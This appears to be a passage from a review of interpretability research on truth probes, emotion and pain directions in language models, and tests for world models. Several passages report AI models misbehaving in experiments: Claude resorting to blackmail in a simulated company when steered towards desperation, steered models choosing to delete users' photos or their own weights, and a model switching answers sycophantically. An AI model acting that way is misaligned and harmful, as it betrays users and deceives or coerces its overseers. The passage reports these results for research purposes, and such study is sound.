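In Othello and in Liu's stories, researchers look for the state of something outside the model, such as the colour of a disc or the location of a football. People may also take directions for truth, emotion and pain as evidence of what the model itself believes or feels, beyond what a text describes. If a direction separates true statements from false ones, the model may believe the true ones, or it may only distinguish things people usually say from things they don't.

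### Looking for truth without labels

People can label statements as true or false only when they know the answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read answers from a model's activations without labels, hoping to recover knowledge stored in the model even when its output is false. They relied instead on the logical constraint that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

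Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and records the activation for each version. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the others, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the last word. A linear probe then gives p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

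[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain outputs, since a probe that always output 0.5 would make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each test set with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

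Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to answer wrongly. Only UnifiedQA was much affected. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if activations keep the right answer when the output is wrong, but the result comes from a single model.

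However, nothing in the loss is specific to truth. Suppose every prompt also included a friend's guess. Exactly one of "Yes" and "No" would match the guess, so a probe that detected the match would have a loss of zero, just like a perfect truth probe. The probe that CCS finds would then depend on which feature is more prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final word, and that CCS implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that this assumption can fail.

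### Labelled statements and the word "not"

Training probes on labelled statements removes some of this freedom. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark fitted probes to simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using activations that had been shown to influence the model's output when swapped. The resulting directions worked across topics and sentence structures. By moving activations along these directions, they also made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This supports the view that the directions are causal mechanisms for short factual statements, where the model's output is easy to check.

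Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were less optimistic. They tested earlier truth classifiers, which failed on negated versions of their training statements. They also argued that a probe may track some other property that coincides with truth in the training data. For example, most true statements in such datasets are also widely believed, so a probe that detects widely believed statements would score just as well unless it was tested on popular misconceptions.

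A probe trained to detect truth using only statements without negation may learn a different property that coincides with truth in its training data. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. In this training data s is always +1, so t and the product ts are identical and the probe could learn either. They differ for "Paris is not in Australia", which is true (t = +1) but has ts = −1. For statements like this, ts is +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not".

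In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found both ts and t in Llama 3.1 8B, at different depths. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, so they ranked almost every negated pair the wrong way round. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that behaves like ts explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and one that behaves like t explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers t explained more than ts.

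An earlier paper concluded from layer 12 that truth occupies a plane rather than a line. Poulis and colleagues think that the model had only partly computed what the sentence claims at that layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's result, on the hypothesis that whether a probe works on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. The failure on negated sentences now seems specific to certain models and layers. The argument that a probe may track a property that merely coincides with truth still holds, because passing one test rules out only one such property.

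### How far a truth direction reaches

Truth probes still fail when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these had an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. The researchers labelled statements by whether they were true and did not check whether the model could work that out, so some of the harder failures may occur because the model has not computed the answer. That can't explain the whole gap for the city statements, because the probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82.

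The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so asking the model to judge a statement seems to change how it represents that statement in a consistent way.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 in two situations:

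- **Sycophancy.** The model first answers a science question alone. It then sees a user who claims expertise and proposes a different answer, and it switches to that answer.
- **Reversed expectations.** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

Neither failure fully discredits the probes. A model that defers to a professed mathematician may have treated the user's opinion as evidence, in which case it wasn't lying. With reversed expectations, the labels are flipped, so a perfect probe for literal truth should score near 0. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes track neither literal truth nor honesty as the researchers define it.

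A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions exist side by side, and that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a general direction. They could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a modified cosine between probes a and b,

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The ordinary cosine gave only 0.56. The improvement is less mysterious than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, another whose readings correlate with it must do well too.

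Steering the model by moving its activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised its confidence in correct answers, but moving them along the general direction made performance slightly worse. These results therefore support the feature reading for the general direction, while the mechanism reading fits the specific directions better.

### Truth on opposite day

Right and wrong answers can switch sides of a truth direction within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B's activations on right and wrong answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then told the model it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. The wrong answers then lay on the "factual" side of the direction and the right ones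 on the other.

The probe might only have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day answers together, but it was still unstable. After they replayed a role-play about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god, the probe placed false answers about chakras on the factual side, while its readings for basic science stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. The readings moved much less after science-fiction stories that the prompt presented as stories.

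Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play rather than a change in the model's beliefs. They also cite a 2025 argument by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues that may explain why training would produce such a direction. The argument is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks how reliable the text is, which depends on who is speaking.

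This is bad news for anyone who wants to use a truth probe as a lie detector. In the chakra conversation the model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the probe's readings moved the same way, so it would have raised no alarm when it was most needed. CCS did no better, and usually fell below chance on questions related to a long conversation. (The researchers read these activations after the model had processed an answer, so the readings do not show what caused the answer. In separate steering tests, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.)

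### Emotion vectors

The central question about emotion is also whose state a direction describes. In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method that Barenholtz describes in *World Properties without World Models*. They had Claude write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics, and told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. The vector for "desperate" is the mean activation on the desperate stories minus the mean activation on stories about the other emotions. The team also projected out the principal components that explained half the variance in activations on neutral dialogues.

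According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), similar emotions have similar vectors, and the main axes roughly correspond to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. Claude also has separate representations for the emotion of the present speaker and that of the other speaker. The present-speaker directions overlap with those from third-person stories, so Claude seems to represent the emotion of whoever is speaking in much the same way as a fictional character's.

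Steering along the vectors had large effects. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that in a simulated company Claude used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" increased this to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0%. In the shutdown experiment described earlier, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail without an intervention, so the starting rate depends heavily on the set-up. Still, a change from 0% to 72% is good evidence that later layers respond to these vectors in ways that affect behaviour.

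Results from small models are harder to interpret. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that steering raised the activation of the target emotion in all nine models tested, by amounts from 17 to 7,591 at similar steering strengths. The paper attributes most of that range to how unevenly the models' activations spread across directions, rather than to how strongly the models represent emotion. Part of any such rise may also be simple arithmetic, as in the film-review example.

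Barenholtz tested how much of the decoding needs a language model. The original stories are not public, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with a Qwen model and the same instructions. Averaged static word vectors separated each emotion from the others on new topics with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification among the 12 emotions was correct 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Even the static vector for the emotion's name, with no stories, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

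A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still use the vocabulary of desperation. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, all things that texts about desperate people mention. The rerun therefore undermines the argument that the vectors must capture concepts because the stories avoid the words.

It doesn't apply to the steering results, or to a set of scenarios in which Sofroniew and colleagues varied one quantity and kept the wording almost constant. In an invented example, "My temperature is 37 degrees" and "My temperature is 41 degrees" have nearly the same average word vector. If a vector for fear responds much more strongly to the second, the model must have combined the number with what it measures. Barenholtz thinks such scenarios and the steering results are the most likely places to find evidence about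 the model itself.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this term claims too much. Fear in an animal narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such reorganisation in a network whose computation has a fixed structure. They also point out that human emotions lack consistent neural signatures, so they think a consistent vector looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

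The argument from fixed structure overlooks that, although a transformer performs the same operations on every token, how much attention each earlier token receives depends on the activations. A fear vector could in principle make later layers attend more to threatening words. Researchers can test this without a new theory of emotion by measuring attention with and without the vector. If attention did narrow, that would be some of the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

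### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, asked whether language models represent pain separately from other unpleasant states. They wrote 200 sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls, which describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. To find the pain direction, they subtracted the mean activation on the controls from the mean on the pain sentences, then removed the principal components that explain half the variance among the controls. In 25 open models, this direction separated held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00.

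The measured similarity between the pain direction and those for fear and negative emotion depends on which sentences serve as controls. Suppose that neutral sentences lie at (0, 0), fear at (2, 0) and pain at (2, 1), where the first number is general distress. Measured from the neutral sentences, pain is (2, 1) and has a cosine of 0.89 with fear. If fear sentences serve as the controls, the pain vector is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0. Tagliabue and colleagues first found an average cosine of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, which seemed to show that pain is distinct from both. When they measured every direction from neutral sentences, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. They now say that pain shares a large component with other unpleasant states and that a smaller, distinct component remains once the shared one is removed.

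Barenholtz found that static vectors also separate pain from the controls, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, and that their cosines with fear and negative emotion change with the baseline in the same way. The language models did better on several tests. For example, they clearly separated pain from intense pleasant experiences, while the static vectors reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71.

Tagliabue and colleagues replied with a test that varies who is suffering. They wrote 420 short conversations in which the user insults or threatens the model, describes their own suffering, or chats about something neutral. Measured in standard deviations from the average conversation, hostility towards the model scored +0.43 on the pain direction, neutral chat −0.35 and the user's suffering −0.60. Directions for fear and negative emotion responded more to the user's suffering than to hostility. The gap between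 hostility and the user's suffering on the pain direction was 1.03, but it ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 in four sets of static vectors, so word associations alone do not produce it.

However, it is strange for a direction named after pain that users describing a migraine or a broken arm scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories, including small talk.

### Whose pain?

The researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, where the model, the assistant character and the next speaker coincide. To separate the three, they swapped the roles so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to answer. The gap between hostility and the speaker's own suffering remained at 77% of its original size. It also persisted when the model played other characters, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, but fell to 22% when the lines came from a book the user was writing.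 These results are consistent with a direction that tracks harm to whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues consider them exploratory, partly because a model may not fully adopt the character a prompt assigns.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested the pain direction by aiming identical insults at the assistant, a coworker or the user. At the late layers used to extract the direction, insults to the assistant raised the reading, but insults to the others raised it more. Insults to the assistant raised it most in 15 of 64 layers of Qwen2.5 32B, mostly early ones, and in only 3 of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. First-person pain moved activations about twice as far along the direction as third-person pain, so the direction carries some information about whose pain a text describes. But "self-directed harm", the phrase in the title of *The Pain Axis*, describes the direction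 well only in certain layers.

### What the pain vector does

Adding the pain vector to the models' activations during neutral prompts made all 25 write about worthlessness, failure and being unloved, and hardly ever about the body. To test the vector's effect on choices, Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models to stop replying that an AI has no feelings, then steered them and offered them two buttons with different consequences. The table shows how often the 32B model chose the destructive button when steered with vectors of equal length.

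| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The effect is fairly specific to the pain vector. The sadness vector came close to matching it when the alternative was to do nothing, but not when the alternative was a lamp. No more than 5 of another 100 random directions matched the pain vector on any of the four comparisons tested. The pain vector did not change accuracy on factual questions, so it had not simply broken the model.

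It is much less clear that the model acts as if it were in pain. An animal in pain tries to make it stop, but the steered model chose a button labelled as relieving its pain, with no penalty attached, 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. Promising relief did not make the model more likely to choose the destructive buttons. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse, the steered model named the destructive one both times in 52% of cases. Steering therefore seems to push the model towards the destructive option more than it makes the model prefer harm. Tagliabue and colleagues describe the effect as disrupted harm avoidance and suggest that it may resemble the passivity of animals that cannot escape pain.

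The effect also depends on the steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. When users insulted the model and no vector was added, it chose the button that only deletes photos in 0 of 560 trials, although such conversations do activate the direction. Removing the direction changed the replies of only one model in 25. This is weak evidence against a causal role, because the models showed no distress that the removal could have relieved. The tests support a mechanism that steering can trigger, but they do not show that it governs ordinary behaviour.

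Tagliabue and colleagues say that they have not shown that any model consciously experiences the pain axis, and that it is unclear whether language models can be conscious at all. They say their experiments leave open two other explanations. Steering may make the model play a character in pain, or the direction may be a concept that the model applies to its own pain rather than the pain itself. They add that on some views even unconscious pain would matter for a model's welfare. Barenholtz likewise does not take the success of static vectors to show that models lack such states.

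### Asking the model

To see whether models would report a change, Ferrara added the pain vector while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. The test used a 7B and an 8B model, one of them also in a version with the fine-tuning that removes denials, with three wordings of the question and four vector strengths. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the models never named pain. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of 120 when it was given only the text it had written under steering. When the vector stayed on during the question, at about the strength used in the original study, models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

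The activations just before the report contained the information, since a linear probe on them distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. At the highest steering strength, an unsteered copy of the model often recognised the emotion in the steered answers when it read them as someone else's writing. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that a state is absent, although a vector that a researcher adds may be harder to report than a state that arises in normal use.

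Ferrara also trained the models to report the vector, and they then named the right condition on every new task. This shows that the models can use the activation to produce the answer, but that ordinary training doesn't teach them to do so. The added training would not make the reports better evidence of feeling, because the researcher supplied the word "pain" as the label for one vector, just as one does when fitting a probe. The same procedure could have taught the model to use an unrelated word.

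## How models generalise to new tasks, and what counts as a world model

Ferrara's models could name the pain vector on new tasks, but only after they were trained on which word went with it. A model with an organised account of a domain should need less training of this kind. For example, someone who knows roughly where Oslo is can work out that the sun sets early there in December without being told. Researchers disagree about what would show that a language model has such an account, partly because they disagree about what it means to represent something.

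### Information, use and error

On the simplest philosophical account, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on this account nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and probes are a natural way to check whether they do. But carrying information is a weak requirement. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Suitable equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

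Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Each of these three criteria comes with an experiment. The first requires a probe to succeed on new inputs. The second requires an intervention that makes all plausible probes less certain about the property, leaves probes for other properties unaffected, and makes the output worse in the expected way. For example, removing grammatical number after "the man with the children" should bring the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" closer together. If the model switched from "is" to "was" instead, the intervention probably disturbed something else.

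The criterion of error goes beyond the tests in earlier sections. Rome lies slightly farther north than New York. Suppose a model gets this wrong, and a latitude probe places New York at 44 degrees instead of 41. If moving the activation to 41 degrees makes the model answer correctly, a misrepresented latitude explains the mistake. If the probe had placed both cities correctly, the mistake arose somewhere else. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved GPT-Neo's representations of cities closer to their true locations. Harding recommends concentrating on inputs that the model gets wrong, because those give an intervention something to repair.

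In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) requires behaviour to be robust but not necessarily successful. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed still has a map, even though they consistently get lost. A model could likewise have accurate latitudes but apply them backwards, and so answer that Oslo's longest days are in December. Correcting a latitude would not fix the model's answers, but changing one would still alter them systematically.

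Harding's criteria apply to one property at a time. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds coherence and uniformity, which are closer to the idea of a world model. For latitude, coherence might require the model's answers about daylight and distance to agree, and uniformity might require the same code to work in Norway and Peru. A single linear code does not seem to meet the uniformity requirement, since probes fitted on other continents badly misplaced the Americas.

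### Definitions of a world model

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. The main disagreement is about whether a world model has to predict change, as it does in reinforcement learning. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines one as an internal model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions, which may omit anything that does not help with prediction or control. By this definition, a latitude direction is not a world model, however accurate it is. It could be part of one if, after reading that someone travelled 1,000 kilometres south from Oslo, the language model placed that person about nine degrees lower in latitude.

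*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* sets actions aside and asks only for a representation of the present state. Let w be the world, α(w) the text that describes it, f the part of the network up to some layer, and g a simple function such as a linear probe. The network contains a world model if

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, here the latitude of the place in the text. Since a large enough network can satisfy this trivially, the paper adds further conditions:

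- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read φ(w) from the input itself.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read φ(w) from the output.
- It is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output.

Latitude may not meet the first condition, because word counts already contain a rough map. The paper therefore says that more work is needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's result is evidence of a learned world model. Barenholtz has since done part of that work with a comparison to static vectors. Latitude would not count as emergent if the model's task were to state latitudes. The paper also allows for *local* world models, which apply only to some inputs, and speculates that general-purpose systems may have only these.

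This definition concerns the network's internals, so perfect behaviour is not enough to meet it. A program could play tic-tac-toe from a table that lists the board for every sequence of moves, but few people would say it has a model of the game.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set the strictest standard. Let z be the system's internal state, a an action and F the system's own prediction of its next internal state. A "faithful" world model satisfies

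F(z at time t, a) = z at time t + 1,

so that predicting the result of an action gives the same internal state as observing it. Two different states of the environment must also never share an internal state. The researchers tested three systems that learn to control a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a jointed arm, and none was faithful. One of them, TD-MPC2, did well on the first two tasks from camera images. When the researchers removed the parts trained to predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned dynamics alone, its scores dropped sharply. The other parts had been making up for poor predictions.

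In a separate demonstration, they gave a planner an exact description of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse. Similarly, a perfect probe for latitude would not show whether the model can work out where a journey ends.

### Learning from a few examples

One could also ignore the activations and look at how a model learns. When a learner has seen only a few examples, its guesses about the rest depend on which cases it treats as alike. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. (It involves no probe in the sense used so far.) The researcher first postulates a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. The researcher then creates many small datasets in which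 the label depends only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and examines its predictions m(x) for other inputs. Two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ are in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ are in different states)

The probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

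Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with two positions, and each input is a list of moves. "Stay" and "right, left" end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2. The two positions can be labelled with 0 or 1 in four ways, and we fine-tune one copy of the model for each labelling. The fine-tuning data are two other sequences, "stay, stay" and "right, stay, stay", which end at positions 1 and 2. The table compares a model that bases its predictions on the final position with one that bases them on the first move. Predictions are in the order "stay"; "right, left"; "right"; "right, stay".

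| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Goes by position | Goes by first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The model that uses position always gives the two inputs in each state the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the best possible here, because the two positions have the same label in half of the datasets. The other model gives "stay" and "right, left" different labels in two datasets, and always gives "right, left" and "right" the same label. Its R-IB is 0.75 and its D-IB is 0.25. A model that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

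The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, not on how the model encodes that state. For Othello, this means researchers don't have to decide whether to label pieces by colour or as "mine" and "yours", a choice that made the results of the first linear probes misleading.

### Planets without Newton

In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, written as lists of planet positions at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, these positions follow from a state made up of relative positions, relative velocities and masses.

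The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of that state. Because states are continuous, the researchers checked whether similar states received similar predictions. They often did not, and orbits in very different states received similar predictions.

They also trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

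F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on our solar system with 1% of the points labelled, the model predicted the other forces poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers searched for short formulas that fitted its predictions. One result was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

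Planets of any mass accelerate equally at the same distance from a sun, so a planet's path does not reveal its mass, and no model could compute the force from positions alone. The researchers took several steps that reduce this problem. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. In the larger experiment, they labelled two points on every test orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its results were no better.

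The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. The formulas show that the model does not follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence for what Vafa and colleagues infer, that the model behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a search for short formulas can easily return different ones when none fits well.

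The language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly when given an orbit with ten labelled points in the prompt. The prompt did not identify the labels as forces, and the models date from 2025 and are now old.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues compared pretrained models with untrained ones of the same design, using Othello and a walker on a line with five positions. Unlike a transformer, the LSTM and Mamba-2 carry a running summary from token to token.

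| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

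The pretrained models' top predictions were legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet pretraining on Othello did not make the transformer any better at respecting boards, and made it worse at distinguishing them. (The Othello test used only openings of up to ten moves. In ordinary games, two sequences that lead to the same board are nearly always the same moves in a different order, so a model could pass by noticing that.)

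The models seem to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of different boards that allowed different moves, and 0.46 for pairs that allowed the same moves. All five designs tested showed this pattern, both on boards and on the line, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

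This seems to conflict with the experiments on Othello-GPT, in which editing the represented board changed the predicted moves. The two results are compatible if a model can use the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task. This may happen because the final layers have largely converted the board into predictions of the next move, and these may be the easiest basis for learning a new label.

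The transformer had also learned more about the board than its scores suggest. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the untrained version, and the number of discs of each colour can't be worked out from the legal moves alone. The scores also change with the amount of data. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58. The scores describe how a model learns from a given number of examples under a given procedure. They are informative within those limits, since models with better scores also tended to do better on new tasks that depended on the board.

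### Kepler's variables and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (February 2026) argued that the orbit model had failed because of how its designers encoded coordinates. The designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, with a random starting vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated at first as those for distant bins, and training only partly corrected this. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Because the model could not measure distance accurately, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

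Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors in its predictions then built up until planets fell into the sun, so they added noise to the positions during training so that the model learned to recover from errors. Even then, the model did not learn Newton's account when it was given 100 past positions, but only when it was given just two.

Two positions are enough because gravity determines acceleration, which is the change in velocity from one step to the next. With positions r₀ and r₁ a short time Δt apart, the next position is approximately

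r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − GM(Δt)² r₁/|r₁|³,

where M is the mass of the sun. Take GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values in their simulations, and a planet on a circular orbit that moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

A linear probe read the force from the model's activations with an R² of about 0.999 when the context was two positions, and about 0.9 when it was 100. The probe read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, which Kepler used to describe planetary motion before Newton, with an R² of about 0.998 for 100 positions and 0.9 for two. The Keplerian model, with 100 positions, also predicted later positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise, so the goal of accurate prediction does not favour a Newtonian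 model.

The reply does not quite overturn the original result. Every sun in its simulations had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which support interpreting the directions as features but don't show whether the two-position model would learn a new task about forces from a few examples.

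### Knowing about the wall

A model can also represent a state correctly and then act as if it did not. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. From the activations, probes estimated the probability of each possible state, which the researchers call the model's belief. They also estimated how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is

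gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move),

with both expectations taken over the decoded belief. Suppose that the probe gives the model an 80% chance of being in cell A and a 20% chance of being in cell B. Moving right leads to a cell worth 3 from A and 0 from B, while moving up leads to a cell worth 1 from either. Moving right is worth 2.4 on average, so a model that moves up has a gap of 1.4.

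Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. However, the decoded beliefs about its location became vaguer after the reasoning. On states absent from the probes' training data, the probe's best guess at the location was right 35% of the time before the reasoning and 13% after it. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but moved that way anyway.

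The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, and random guessing among four moves would predict 25%. Part of the gap may come from errors in these estimates. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

The interventions do not depend on these estimates. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning could predict how decided the model was. But adding a vector for a particular move at that point produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector did. Inserting written reasoning from a different decision usually made the model favour that decision's move. The model can reread the text at every step, which might explain why changing a few activations had so little effect. The researchers note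 that other interventions might work better.

The wall cases meet Harding's criterion for information but not the one for use, at least for those decisions. They do not show that the model lacks an account of the maze, just as a person who walks into a glass door may still know where the door is.

### What a failed test rules out

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher has to postulate a world model before testing for it. A failure is evidence that the model either does not organise the domain by the postulated states or does not rely on them when it learns with the training method and number of examples used in the test, but it does not show which.

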